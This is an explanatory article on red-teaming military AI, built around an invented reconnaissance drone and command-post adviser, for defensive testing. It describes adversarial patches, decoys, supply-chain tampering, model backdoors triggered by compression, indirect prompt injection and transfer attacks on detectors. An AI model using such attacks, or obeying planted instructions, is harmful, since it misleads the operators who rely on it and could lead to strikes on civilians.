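# Red-teaming AI systems against deception and the fog of war: how it is done and where it falls short

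## What adversarial testing of security AI is

In adversarial testing of security AI, testers attack an AI system as an enemy would, to learn how it fails before a real enemy does. Armed forces and security agencies plan to rely on these systems to recognise targets in images, steer vehicles, summarise intelligence and guard computer networks. Ordinary software testers check whether a product meets its specification, while adversarial testers assume an opponent who has studied the product, or guessed how it works, and who gains when it fails.

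In an invented example, an army battalion flies a small reconnaissance drone to look for armoured vehicles. A recognition model on board labels what the camera picks up, and the drone radios short reports to a command post. There, a language model, an AI that reads and writes text, combines those reports with messages from patrols and neighbouring units and recommends actions to an officer, who decides what to do.

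### Basic terms

The *system under test* is the whole fielded system, with its sensors, data links, model, software and operators. In the invented example, it includes everything from the camera lens to the officer, so engineers who test the recognition model on stored photographs have tested only one part of it.

A *red team* is a group of people who play the enemy to find out how a system or plan fails. For the drone, it might be six engineers with a budget for plywood, canvas and paint. CART's *Glossary of Common Red Teaming Terms* (2019), from the University at Albany, uses "blue team" for the team that owns the system or plan and "white team" for the one that coordinates the exercise. Some tests use a script, a search program or a trained model instead of a human enemy. The general term for whatever plays the enemy is *simulated adversary*.

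Engineers run a *developmental test* while they are still building a system, to find and fix faults. For example, they might count how often the drone's model mistakes a lorry for a tank in ten thousand labelled images. An *operational test* puts typical users in realistic conditions to judge whether the system works for its mission. For example, a tired lieutenant with a weak radio link might use the drone and adviser to find a tank company on an exercise ground. A *fielding decision* is the formal decision to put the system into use, with or without restrictions. The United States has its own test rules for this decision.

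The US Air Force has traditionally kept developmental and operational testing separate, according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023). An aircraft that fails its operational test goes back to developmental testing, and one that passes is cleared for use. The National Academies conclude that this sequence worked well for most weapon systems for seventy years but fails for AI. Developers have to retrain a model as conditions change, and each retrained model has to be tested again under both the old and new conditions.

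*Deception* is action meant to make an opponent believe something false, or remain unsure, and act to its own disadvantage. For example, a crew might park inflatable tanks on a ridge so that a drone reports a company there and an officer sends his reserve to the wrong valley. *Military Deception* (2012), a doctrine manual of the US armed forces, defines the activity by its effect on enemy decision makers, who must do something, or fail to do something, that helps the deceiver's mission. A false label on a screen is therefore only a step towards deception. *military deception*, a page from the Federation of American Scientists, quotes Army guidance on two kinds of deception: those that increase doubt, which can keep a hesitant commander from acting at all, and those that play to what a commander already believes and leave him "especially certain and very wrong".

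The *fog of war* is the missing, late, false and contradictory information on which people decide in conflict. The officer faces it when the drone's report of eleven vehicles arrives forty minutes late, alongside a patrol's report of none. Kiesling (2001) points out that Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general usually credited with the phrase, never used it, and that only one passage of his book uses fog as an image for uncertainty. Clausewitz did write in that book, *On War*, that most information in war is contradictory, false or doubtful, and that contradiction is the lucky case because it makes an officer look harder. Inexperienced officers are worse off when "one report supports another, confirms it, magnifies it", and all of them are wrong. If two of the invented adviser's incoming reports come from the same misread image, their agreement adds no evidence, and a summary that merges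 them into one confident sentence hides their shared source.

*Distribution shift* is a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. For example, a model trained to recognize tanks in photographs of summer fields encounters distribution shift when it snows. The National Academies consider distribution shift certain for any deployed model.

### Three causes of failure

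A wrong report from the drone may therefore come from a hostile act, from poor information, or from conditions unlike the training data. The error looks the same on the screen in each case, but the remedy differs. Engineers who trace a missed tank to snow can collect winter images and retrain the model. If the radio link dropped half the frames, retraining does not help, and the battalion needs a better link or a system that flags the gap. Netting that an enemy crew has hung to defeat this particular model is harder to deal with, because new images of the netting help only until the crew changes it. Unlike snow, the crew can be an *adaptive attacker*, one who studies the system and its defences and changes method in response.

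In practice the causes arrive together. Callahan (2025), in *The Practical Role of ‘Test and Evaluation’ in Military AI*, describes a hypothetical surveillance system that has to monitor a convoy of identical commercial pickup trucks, of a type that both civilians and irregular fighters drive. He draws the lesson that testers should try such a system on thousands of ambiguous scenes before anyone trusts it. (His employer, Scale AI, builds evaluations of AI models, so he has an interest in the conclusion, though it is hard to quarrel with.)

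Suppose the invented drone flies over that convoy. Fighters are travelling among the civilians and chose these trucks because civilians use them, which is the hostile act. Low cloud and a weak link leave the adviser with one blurred frame and an hour-old message about gunmen on the same road, which is poor information. The recognition model was trained on pickups in another country, where a covered load bed usually meant a military vehicle, which is distribution shift. The adviser reports a probable hostile column and recommends a strike, but several of the trucks are full of families. A clear second image or a better training set might have prevented the error. So a red team can test disguise, bad links and unfamiliar trucks separately, see the system cope with each, and still miss the failure that their combination produces.

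### The systems concerned

*Target recognition*, in which a computer-vision model classifies objects in images or video, is the most familiar use. Callahan warns that near-perfect accuracy in a clean test environment is little evidence of how well a model will perform on a battlefield where a commercial vehicle can pass for a military truck. The National Academies note that a mislabelled object is trivial in a demonstration but grave once the label informs a targeting decision.

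*Autonomous vehicles* move based on what they perceive, often with no officer in between to catch a mistake. Civilian developers manage this risk by collecting large amounts of driving data. Their fleets record continually, some of them saving the moments when the software and the human driver disagree, and engineers use simulators for rare events. The National Academies doubt that the air force can simply buy the same tools, because many commercial ones depend on a constant, fast connection to a data centre, which the air force can't count on in most of its operating environments, especially in a crisis. A military vehicle may therefore carry a known fault for longer, which gives an opponent more time to exploit it.

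*Language-model advisers and agents*, unlike recognition models, produce output that has no simple right answer. An adviser writes a summary or a recommendation; an agent also acts, for instance by searching files or sending messages. Callahan reports on a benchmark by Scale AI and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, that tested prominent language models on national security scenarios written by experts. The models recommended escalation more readily for the United States and the United Kingdom than for China, Russia or India. No enemy had tampered with the models, so the result reflects their own leanings, which an enemy who knew of them could try to exploit. Because these systems read text, they are also vulnerable to a *planted instruction*, or indirect prompt injection, which is text written to redirect a system and hidden in the material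 it takes in.

*Network defence* covers AI that sifts traffic and user behaviour for signs of intrusion. Opponents disguise their activity as ordinary use, and the fog comes from incomplete logs and false alarms. Red teams have attacked computer networks for decades, but little has been published about red-teaming the AI inside them. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) draws on a review of 69 papers about cyber red-teaming, none of which described a team exploiting an AI component. Teams may well have done so without publishing.

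### From war games to model outputs

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" in red-teaming to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop game of the early nineteenth-century Prussian army in which red pieces stood for the enemy, although it relies partly on popular histories. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, a research institute working for the US government, ran simulations in which red meant the Soviet Union. Two groups at RAND built rival versions of a "Cold War Game" in the mid-1950s. According to *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), one group failed because it could not turn human behaviour into accurate entries for game-theory matrices, while the social scientists' version spread to universities and the State Department.

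By the start of this century, the military used the term "red team" very broadly. The Defense Science Board's *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003) applied it to surrogate enemies, devil's advocates and independent advisory boards, all of which deliberately challenged an organisation's own plans and assumptions. In one missile-defence programme, small groups of young officers and civilian engineers, with no access to classified information, designed and often built countermeasures to American systems, some of which worked in flight tests. The board could not tell whether the programme had taken much notice. It was harsher about Millennium Challenge 2002, a large military experiment whose organisers promised the opposing force some freedom of action and then orchestrated events so that it had none.

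Computer security adopted the term "red teaming" and narrowed it from challenging war plans to testing networks. Majumdar and colleagues date the first such teams to the National Security Agency, the US signals-intelligence service, in the 1980s. An annex to an earlier advisory report, the Defense Science Board's *The Cyber Operations Readiness Triad (CORT)* (2001), listed red teaming beside vulnerability assessments and vulnerability evaluations as parts of one scheme. The current US government definition, in NIST's glossary entry *red team*, covers people authorized to emulate an enemy's attack "against an enterprise's security posture". This is now the everyday sense too. WTOP's *Red teaming, the Cold War-era tactic now used to test cybersecurity defenses* (2026), for example, opens with hackers slipping through a company's network. AI developers adopted the word after the release of ChatGPT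 in November 2022, and within a year the DEF CON hacker conference hosted what was then the largest AI red-teaming exercise. For language models, red-teaming came to mean interacting with a model to draw out incorrect or harmful answers.

### The dispute over the narrow meaning

Majumdar and colleagues object that this last version loses most of the value of red-teaming, because a team that receives a finished model and hunts for bad outputs cannot question whether anyone should have built it. They want red teams at seven stages, from the first idea through data collection and deployment to retirement, with model testing as only one part of the work. At the idea stage, a red team for the invented drone would ask whether the battalion needs a language-model adviser at all, and what the officer must never receive from it. But the Defense Science Board had already warned that a heavy-handed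 red team that arrives too early can condemn promising ideas. Narrow tests also have the advantage of being easy to repeat and count. The usual measure is the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that produce the wrong output the attacker wanted. It leaves out the *mission effect*, the change an attack makes to the outcome of the mission, which is what matters to a commander.

Sinha and colleagues also object to testing the model alone, but their remedy is to treat AI red-teaming as a branch of cyber red-teaming. Their main argument is that attackers exploit the weakest part of a system, whether it is a neural network or a badly protected server. The literature they draw on shows that AI and cyber red teams each miss what the other covers. All 99 papers on AI red-teaming described an attack on an AI component, but none reported making a preparatory agreement with the system's owner,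 scanning for weak points, or exploiting conventional software, which are all routine for cyber teams. Cyber teams also work from explicit profiles of likely attackers, follow written rules of engagement, and have settled procedures for disclosing flaws. AI red-teaming lacks such disclosure procedures, and flaws can spread as a result. Researchers who found a way to extract training data from a model told OpenAI, which fixed it, yet Google later released models with the same flaw.

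Sinha and colleagues also set out the opposing view, that AI differs in kind from other software and that a cybersecurity frame would impose the wrong structure at a time of rapid change. There is evidence for the difference. A programmer can often fix a conventional flaw with a small change to the code, whereas researchers have made little progress in over a decade on stopping manipulated images from fooling classifiers. Sinha and colleagues answer that security engineers already deal with unpatchable flaws, such as the Spectre weakness in processors, by layering defences around them. Majumdar and colleagues also want to borrow from cybersecurity, but they are less sure that its methods will carry over to systems whose behaviour is probabilistic.

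Cyber practice is useful here because it leads a red team to test the drone's radio link as well as its recognition model. But the cyber definition of red-teaming is built on an enterprise's security posture, so it doesn't easily cover a decoy such as a plywood tank, which doesn't involve breaking into a system. Decoys fit better under the older military idea of a surrogate enemy who may use any trick the real one has. Callahan wants the US military to create specialised AI red teams that try to fool systems into breaching the law of armed conflict, and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, has a programme called SABER for red-teaming battlefield AI.

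## Deciding who the attacker is and what it can reach

A red team cannot imitate every possible enemy, so it describes the one it will imitate before planning any attacks. Security engineers call this description a threat model. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) tested whether printed patterns, known as adversarial patches, can hide a car from a detector that uses aerial images. Their threat model specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge, capability and strategy. The attacker wants to lower the detector's confidence that any vehicle is present. The attacker knows everything about the detector, refines the pattern on a computer, then prints it and places it on or beside the car. Writing down these assumptions lets critics challenge specific ones, for instance by objecting that no real enemy would know so much.

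NIST's (2025) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning uses similar headings and adds the stage of the system's life at which the attack happens. A military test also needs to specify the enemy's budget, which may be money and soldiers or a number of attempts. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022), in the RAND study *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, advise the Pentagon to estimate what each attack would cost an adversary. In *STROKE* (2026), which tests small marks that fool image classifiers, the attacker may query the model at most 10,000 times and cover about 2 per cent of the picture.

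Time covers how long the enemy has to prepare and how long the effect must last. Tolerance of exposure is how willing the enemy is to get caught. A trick that defenders notice may work only once, because they can retrain the model on it, so an enemy who needs to hide something for a month will avoid anything conspicuous, while one who needs only twenty minutes may not care.

### From the scene to the screen

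In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, Bastian (2025) marks eight points where a battlefield AI system can be attacked, from the physical environment to the step where the model labels a new image. The table below regroups these points for the hypothetical drone and adds the officer's display, which comes after the last step in his diagram.

| Point of attack | What an enemy could change | Access it needs |
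|---|---|---|
| Scene | Paint, netting, decoys, printed patterns, radar reflectors | Presence on the ground |
| Sensors | Glare in the camera, false radar echoes, or the image itself | A light or transmitter in range; for the image itself, a way into the hardware |
| Data links | Delays and gaps, or the content of reports | A transmitter in range; for the content, the encryption keys |
| Stored training data | Images and their labels | A public data set that accepts contributions, a break-in or an insider |
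| Model and its software | The model's parameters, or the code that runs it | A supplier, a public download site or a break-in |
| Updates | The images used for retraining, or the update file | Presence in front of the camera; for the file, a break-in |
| Display | The number, order or wording of reports | The command post's network; for a flood of false alarms, only the scene |

An enemy who changes the scene bypasses everything that a network defender guards. If the developers retrain the model on what the drone records, the enemy also influences the next training set. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) describes a trade-off in keeping training data apart from operational networks, which prevents some attacks but stops developers from updating models in near real time.

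An attack on a sensor can happen deeper inside the machine than people expect. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) includes a method that intercepts camera data before the computer's operating system processes it, which encrypting a drone's radio link would not stop.

The training data and the model often come from outside the armed forces. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, point out that most organisations rely on public or commercial data because collecting and labelling their own is expensive. An enemy who can read the training images can exploit them without altering them, by looking for what they lack. Smith and Ingram, who work at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, also collect cases of tampered models and software. In early 2024, investigators found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging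 Face, a public site for sharing AI models, and a year later others were found exploiting the same weakness. In late 2022, an attacker published a harmful package under the name of a real component of PyTorch, a widely used AI library. The standard installer fetched the fake package, which sent out user names and files.

Compression is a less obvious opening. Engineers shrink a large model so that it fits on a drone's small computer, and researchers have shown that an attacker can prepare a model so that the shrinking itself sets off the bad behaviour. A red team that tests only the full-size model would miss it. (Hidden triggers of other kinds raise a harder problem about what any test can prove.)

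The National Academies judge that the most likely risks to an AI system come through ordinary cyber access to its data, model, software or output. They start from the *attack surface*, the set of points where an attacker can enter a system, affect it or extract data from it. Because an AI component is software that runs on data, it has the whole attack surface of ordinary software and more. On its own, it is exposed mainly through its supply chain. Once it is connected to a larger system, attackers can also reach it through sensor feeds and interfaces with other programs. Once it is in use, an attacker can also shape its inputs, influence its retraining, and use its outputs to reconstruct some of its training data.

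Smith and Ingram agree that cyber attacks on the AI part of a system are often more practical than mathematically designed inputs, but only if the attacker already has cyber access. The soldiers facing the drone may not have that access, though they may have plenty of netting. The National Academies' ranking is also a committee's judgement about air force systems rather than a count of attacks. It supports including a cyber attacker in the test plan, but doesn't justify leaving out attackers who have netting and no cyber access.

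### White-box, grey-box and black-box tests

The *access level* of a test is what its attacker knows or can use. In a white-box test, the red team has the model's architecture (the layout of its layers) and parameters (the numbers set during training). In a black-box test, it has neither, so it can send the model inputs and observe the outputs, or build a stand-in model and attack that, hoping the same attack works on the real one. A grey-box test is anything in between, such as one where the team has the training images but not the model.

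White-box tests find more faults per day because a program that has the model's parameters can calculate how to change each pixel to increase the model's error. A black-box attacker may need thousands of queries to get the same result. Woo and Lee gave their attacker full knowledge for another reason, to find an upper bound on the harm a printable patch could do. Such a bound holds only if the team tries hard to find the worst attack, and only for the kind of attack it tries, so a white-box test of patches puts no upper bound on the harm from smoke or decoys.

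A black-box test is closer to the position of most real enemies, and it can stop engineers from spending a year on a fault that nobody outside could reach. Its weakness is that the red team has limited time. The team might have two weeks with the drone, while an enemy might watch it for six months, notice which vehicles it circles back to look at, and recover a drone that crashes. If a black-box test finds nothing, the reason may only be that the team needed more time.

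Zhang and colleagues measured how much each piece of knowledge is worth to an attacker. They trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, a public collection of about 60,000 tiny pictures in ten equally common classes, and it labelled 73 per cent of clean test images correctly. They then attacked it from five positions:

- With full knowledge of the model, the attacker cut its accuracy to 8 per cent.
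- With the training data and the architecture but not the parameters, to 10 per cent.
- With the architecture alone, to 15 per cent.
- With the training data alone, to 16 per cent.
- With neither, to 18 per cent.

Random guessing would score about 10 per cent, and even the attacker who knew nothing reduced the model to nearly that level. Secrecy raised the model's score under attack by only ten percentage points.

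That result probably understates the value of secrecy for a military system. The attacker without the training data still took images from the same uniform collection, and a stand-in model trained on such similar images will share many of the target's weaknesses. When Zhang and colleagues blurred the attacker's training images to imitate a different sensor, the target's accuracy rose from 18 to 20 per cent, a small effect in the expected direction. They recommend that the Pentagon repeat the measurement on its own production models.

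A test team can try several access levels in turn, starting with the most access. *Fragile Reconstruction* (2026), on software that detects AI-generated images, begins with a white-box attack to establish the worst case and then removes the attacker's knowledge in steps until none is left. For the drone, the difference between two steps would show how much protection comes from keeping a particular piece of information secret. Guarding the model file is a serious defence if patches made with it hide nine tanks in ten and patches made without it hide one in ten, but not if the two results are close.

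### The RAND feasibility study

Zhang and colleagues also asked whether an enemy could carry out such attacks in the field. They imagined an American force searching for one valuable enemy asset with cameras, imaging radar and intercepted voice traffic, using AI to sift all three because humans could review only a small part. The enemy wants to stay hidden. The researchers assume that the enemy can't break into American networks, since an intruder who could would have more destructive options than altering pixels.

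For the camera case, the researchers drove a Jeep through high desert and dense foliage while a drone filmed it from up to 400 feet. They designed patches with full knowledge of three detection models. On a computer, the patches cut detection almost to zero. Outdoors, they caused detection errors at low altitude, but above roughly 100 feet the camera could no longer resolve the pattern and the effect disappeared. The study estimates that an enemy would need patches at least the size of football fields against large surveillance aircraft at their usual distances. The models were also poorly suited to the test, because two of the three had been trained on satellite images of urban and semi-urban areas, and one often misclassified the Jeep as a building even without a patch.

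The study also argues that a patch that worked 99 per cent of the time would still expose a moving vehicle once every 3.3 seconds, because it would fail in one frame out of every hundred and video runs at 30 frames a second. This assumes that failures happen at random. A patch that fools a model in one frame will often fool it in the next, so the real gaps between sightings could be much longer.

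For radar, the researchers simulated corner reflectors, cheap metal shapes that return a strong echo. Reflectors placed on vehicles cut the recognition model's score from 57 to 32 on a 100-point scale that rewards both finding a vehicle and naming it correctly. Reflectors scattered at random had no effect. Retraining brought the score back to 56, and even without retraining, a cluster of bright echoes can prompt someone to look more closely.

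In the voice case, crude methods worked better than a mathematically designed attack. A speaker-identification model recognised 82 per cent of Mandarin clips. The designed attack reduced that to 70 per cent, ordinary static to 56 and a lower sampling rate to 32. The designed attack was at a slight disadvantage because its inventors built it to fool transcription software, not speaker identification. But it also failed when the researchers played it into a microphone and sent it by radio.

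Zhang and colleagues conclude from these cases that attacks designed to hide objects from AI pose less risk to the Pentagon than academic research implies, and that older methods are often cheaper and better. The evidence is strongest for high-flying surveillance. It is weaker for the battalion's small drone, which may well drop below 100 feet to inspect a suspicious shape.

### Stolen access and transfer

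The usual reply is that an enemy can steal the information it lacks or attack without it. The National Academies find that attacks needing unimpeded access to a model are "unlikely to be practical" against protected air force systems, but warn that an enemy could develop an attack on a more accessible model and use it on the protected one, which researchers call *transfer*.

Smith and Ingram's cases of model theft come from civilian software, so they show that theft is possible but not how often an enemy steals models from an army. Drones offer a simpler route, since every one that falls behind enemy lines carries a copy of its model. Zhang and colleagues tested training several models on separate portions of the data, so that the defender can switch to a spare if the enemy steals the one in use. This made the models much less accurate. Under the black-box attack, models that were each trained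 on a third of the data were 10 to 12 per cent accurate, against 18 per cent for a single model trained on all of it.

Recent work mostly supports the warning about transfer. In *Beyond Crash* (2026), the attacker has one version of a self-driving model and the victim's car runs another. A patch made for the first version worked about as well on the second as one made with the car's actual parameters, though both versions used the same type of image-processing network. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that patches made on two detectors substantially degraded others the attacker had never seen, and that the effect survived printing and photographing. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) found similar transfer for whole-vehicle camouflage, but its physical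 test used a projector and 3D-printed model cars, not military vehicles in field conditions. Woo and Lee tested a real vehicle and found that a sheet of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on its roof cut the detector's score to roughly 20 to 34 per cent of its normal level, but their attacker had full knowledge of the detector.

The best evidence against easy transfer comes from a hardened detector. *PBCAT* (2025) describes a way to train detectors on examples of such attacks. Patches made on an ordinary version of a detector "almost lose the ability" to fool the hardened one, which also resisted transferred attacks better than white-box ones. So the two positions conflict less than they seem to. An attacker may need little inside knowledge to fool an undefended model, but that knowledge is more useful against a hardened one, so a team testing a hardened model should take its theft more seriously.

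### An attacker for the invented drone

The drone's test team might write a page like the one below. Its details are invented, but each is specific enough for an intelligence officer to dispute.

| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| Attacker | An engineer platoon supporting an armoured brigade |
| Goal | For 48 hours the officer believes that a wood holding thirty armoured vehicles is empty, and keeps his reserve elsewhere |
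| Knowledge | The make of the drone, its usual height and hours, and published research on similar recognition models; not the training images or the parameters |
| Access | Full control of the wood and the road into it; jammers that can interrupt the radio link but not read or alter it; no way into the training data, the updates or the command post |
| Budget | Thirty soldiers, netting, paint, brushwood, a shop-bought drone to check their own work, and one engineer with a laptop |
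| Time | Six weeks to prepare, one night to put everything in place |
| Tolerance of exposure | Discovery after 48 hours does no harm; anything that attracts a second look before then ruins the plan |

The last line rules out brightly patterned patches, which might blind the model but would be obvious to anyone who saw the picture. It also makes long jamming risky, because a silent radio is itself a warning. The red team will probably spend most of its time on netting and brushwood, which can fool people as well as models.

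This is a grey-box attacker, but if the enemy recovers a crashed drone with readable memory, the team should assume full knowledge and run white-box tests too. The National Academies recommend research on enemies who rely on camouflage and concealment without breaking into anything, and on enemies who break in first. The test team could therefore write a companion page in which the attacker has the same goal but is an intelligence service that has broken into the contractor that ships the drone's updates.

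A common mistake is to choose an attacker because it is easy to simulate. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier review that found many of the field's assumed attackers unrealistic or contrived, and their own work has some of the same problem. In their comparison of access levels, the attacker could alter every pixel of an image inside the system, which they elsewhere call impractical. They also left out decoys, such as inflatable tanks, because they lacked time and resources and their sponsor preferred to exclude them, so their reassuring conclusion does not cover decoys. A limit of 10,000 queries is just as convenient for a laboratory. Soldiers in a wood cannot test 10,000 arrangements of netting on a passing drone, although an engineer with a captured drone might be able to.

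The other common mistake is to test only the model. In 2022 Jane Pinelis, of the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, described four steps of testing: the algorithm in a laboratory, its integration into a larger system, its use by people, and an operational test. According to the summary in the National Academies' *Testing, Evaluating, and Assessing Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Systems Under Operational Conditions* (2023), she placed the check on resilience to hostile action in the laboratory step. A team that looked for attacks only at that step would miss those on everything around the model. Suppose the drone's model spots three of the thirty vehicles despite the netting. The enemy jams the link for twenty minutes, the report arrives late, and the language-model adviser merges it with a patrol's message that the wood looked quiet, so the officer leaves his reserve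 where it is. A test of the model alone would record the three detections and miss everything that happened afterwards.

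## Turning military deception into test cases

The engineer platoon in the wood has a goal, a budget and six weeks, but the test team still has to decide which tricks the platoon will try. The possible tricks are unlimited, and a team that only brainstorms will probably keep coming back to the ones it knows. Scholars of military deception have sorted tricks into a few kinds, and testers can use their schemes as checklists to see what a test plan leaves out.

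### Six forms of deception

Bell and Whaley's *Cheating*, a book that draws on war, stage magic, sport and animal behaviour, divides deception into hiding what is real and showing what is false. Hiding takes three forms:

- *Masking* makes the real thing blend into its background. The Soviet navy once sailed a noisy submarine from Murmansk to Cuba directly beneath a merchant ship, whose sound covered it for a time.
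- *Repackaging* makes the real thing look like something else. During the Second World War, Americans made an aircraft factory in Burbank, California, look like a suburb from the air.
- *Dazzling* blurs the details of something the opponent knows is there. In 1944 General Patton's planners could not hide that his Third Army was moving, because its radio traffic gave it away, so they sent movement orders to five "Third Armies".

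Showing also takes three:

- *Mimicking* copies features of a real thing. Outside Liège in 1914, 20,000 German soldiers wore the badges of five different corps, and the Belgians withdrew their infantry from what looked like an army of 150,000.
- *Inventing* creates a false thing, such as a dummy airfield or a forged document.
- *Decoying* offers a false alternative to an opponent who knows that something is coming. An American football quarterback does this when he looks left and runs right.

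The last term causes confusion. Soldiers call an inflatable tank a decoy, but Bell and Whaley class rubber tanks as inventing.

In their account, a deceiver builds every trick out of features the opponent can perceive, and should use as few as possible. A hat on a stick has only one feature of a soldier, and it still draws fire. When the opponent uses AI, the deceiver needs to know which features the model relies on, which may differ from those a person would look at. To pass off a farm pickup as a military vehicle to a human observer, a crew might need a gun mount and a coat of paint. A tarpaulin might be enough for the invented drone's model, which associates covered load beds with military vehicles.

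Bell and Whaley claim that there are exactly six ways to cheat and that anything else is not true deception, which makes their list complete by definition. A single disguise can change form. The book treats the soldiers in *Macbeth* who carry branches from Birnam Wood as masked while nobody notices them, and as dazzling the enemy once they march. The form can also depend on the observer, since a bright adversarial patch masks a car only from the model. An empty row in a test plan is therefore a useful warning, but a plan with all six rows filled may still have gaps.

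Test cases often leave out timing. When the Allies prepared to invade Sicily in 1943, the British pretended to plan landings elsewhere in the Mediterranean and twice pretended to postpone them, so the Germans were unsure when and where to expect an attack. A team that only varies how the vehicles look would not test an enemy who learns the drone's flying hours and moves between flights.

### Confident error and added doubt

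*Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception* (Daniel, Herbig and colleagues, 1980) separates *misleading* deceptions, which create false certainty, from *ambiguity-increasing* ones, which add doubt. The US Army makes a similar distinction. Germany used a misleading deception in 1941, when it explained its build-up on the Soviet border as an exercise connected with the invasion of Britain. It also encouraged Stalin's belief that an ultimatum would come before any attack, and the invasion surprised him completely.

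Doubt can lead an opponent to wait or to spread his forces thinly. Before the Normandy landings, the Allies also threatened Scandinavia, southern France, Italy and the eastern Mediterranean. The Germans found some of these threats more plausible than others, but together they helped keep troops in Norway and the Balkans that Germany needed in France.

In practice the two effects overlap. Strategic deceivers usually try to mislead, because that gains them the most, but a careful commander rarely relies on a single expectation, so the result is often doubt. Daniel and colleagues place the deception that pointed the Germans to Calais about three-quarters of the way towards full conviction. Hitler and most of his generals were quite sure that the main attack would come there, yet they kept forces along the coast from Belgium to Cherbourg.

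Testers need different measures for deception that misleads and deception that only adds doubt. The attack success rate suits the first, but an enemy who only wants to add doubt needs no particular output. Suppose the drone labels the same shape a tank on one pass, a lorry on the next and unknown on the third. None of these labels was the attacker's target, so the success rate may be zero, but the officer may hold his reserve back for two hours while he waits for a fourth pass. The team should therefore also record how often the labels change and how long the officer delays. A system that reports its uncertainty accurately is better protected against misleading tricks, but it can still cause the delay that an enemy wants.

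### Planning back from the action

According to Daniel and colleagues, a deceiver has three goals in sequence: to shape the opponent's beliefs, to influence his actions, and to benefit from those actions. They object that people often call a deception successful when it has achieved only the first. The U.S. Marine Corps manual on deception likewise sets out the goal first, then the objective, then the target.

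An Allied failure shows why the order matters. In 1943 the Allies staged preparations for an invasion of France that September, hoping to draw the German air force into costly battles. German intelligence judged that Britain lacked the resources to invade that summer. The air force stayed away, and German troops kept leaving France for the eastern front. The following year the British had 35 to 40 divisions available and simulated about twice that number. This time the Germans expected a landing at Calais and kept strong forces there for six weeks after the real invasion began in Normandy.

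The drone's test team can also work backward from the officer's decision. The platoon in the wood wants him to keep his reserve elsewhere. He will do so if the language-model adviser describes the wood as quiet and nothing contradicts it. The adviser will give that description if the drone reports no vehicles and the patrols report no engines. So the test needs silent engines as well as netting, and the netting only has to work from the drone's usual height. A team that started from the recognition model would have worked only on the netting, and might have spent weeks perfecting it for close-up pictures that the drone never takes.

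Daniel and colleagues also list what can happen to a planted signal. It may reach the opponent as the deceiver intended, change on the way, arrive intact but be interpreted differently, arrive and be dismissed, or never arrive. Testers can record which of these happened to each of their own tricks. If the camera never filmed an inflatable tank, for example, the model was not tested on it, and counting the missing alarm as a success overstates the detector's performance.

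### The forms applied to the drone

The table below gives one invented test for each form. Each row starts from what the enemy wants the officer to do.

| Form | Action the enemy wants | What the team stages | What the team records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | He leaves his reserve where it is | Thirty armoured vehicles under netting and brushwood, engines off | Vehicles found, and whether any report changes the officer's mind |
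| Repackaging | He lets a column pass | Military lorries fitted out as farm traffic | Labels given, and whether the column gets through |
| Dazzling | He waits | Vehicles that move in plain view, with dust and smoke over their number and direction | Changes of label and count, and length of the delay |
| Mimicking | He guards the wrong road | A few tractors that raise the dust of a tank company | Reported size of the force, and troops moved |
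| Inventing | He sends his reserve to the wrong valley | Inflatable tanks on a ridge, with track marks and radio traffic | False alarms, and distance the reserve travels |
| Decoying | He defends the northern bridge | A few real tanks that drive openly towards it while the main force waits in the south | Forces left at the southern bridge |

In the decoying test, the officer can defend the wrong bridge even when the recognition model labels every vehicle correctly. Retraining the model would not help, because its labels are already correct.

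The team would run each test alone first, so that it can trace a failure to its cause, and then combine them as an enemy would. Inflatable tanks on the ridge, for instance, make anyone less likely to look hard at the wood. The team also needs runs with real tanks in the open and true reports, because a system that rejected everything as fake would pass a test made only of fakes. Human analysts also dismiss genuine evidence. Daniel and colleagues cite a survey of ten cases in which an apparent intelligence windfall reached an enemy. The recipients believed all five that were planted and dismissed four of the five genuine ones as too good to be true.

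It is hard to tell from history how many test runs should include deception. *Military Deception in Focus*, which examines a random sample of 40 historical battles, finds deception in 30 to 53 per cent of military operations, while earlier estimates exceeded 80 per cent. Even the lower range justifies making deception a routine part of testing. But these figures come mostly from contests between people, and an enemy may attempt deception more often if it thinks a model is easier to fool than a staff officer.

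### A Chinese exercise and its doctrine

Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* describes a night exercise at Zhurihe, a training ground in the Gobi Desert. The Blue force, which used AI-assisted targeting, fired on what it took for the Red force's artillery and appeared to destroy it. When Blue began to move its guns, the controllers stopped the exercise and announced that Blue had lost more than half of its fire units. The Red commander said he had set out decoy guns and "professional stand-ins", which imitated the signatures of units and troops. Blue had revealed the positions of its guns by firing at these decoys.

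Here Red wanted Blue to open fire, and a test of the detector alone would have recorded only some false alarms. The evidence is limited, though, because it rests on the winner's own explanation, and the account doesn't give the number of decoys or separate the AI's errors from those of the soldiers who used it.

Chinese military writers have a broader doctrine for such fights, which they call counter-AI warfare. An article in *PLA Daily*, the newspaper of the People's Liberation Army, argues for attacking an opponent's data, algorithms and computing power together. Attacks on data include junk information and false examples, as well as coatings and emitters that give a vehicle the radar, heat or even engine-vibration signature of another type. Attacks on algorithms use inputs designed to exploit a model's weaknesses, or manoeuvres that depart from the patterns it has learned. Attacks on computing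 power range from strikes on data centres to floods of electromagnetic noise that tie up scarce processors.

The last category, unlike the six forms, shows that a decoy uses up the defender's time and computing power even when the model eventually rejects it. Testers should therefore measure how long the system takes as well as what it concludes.

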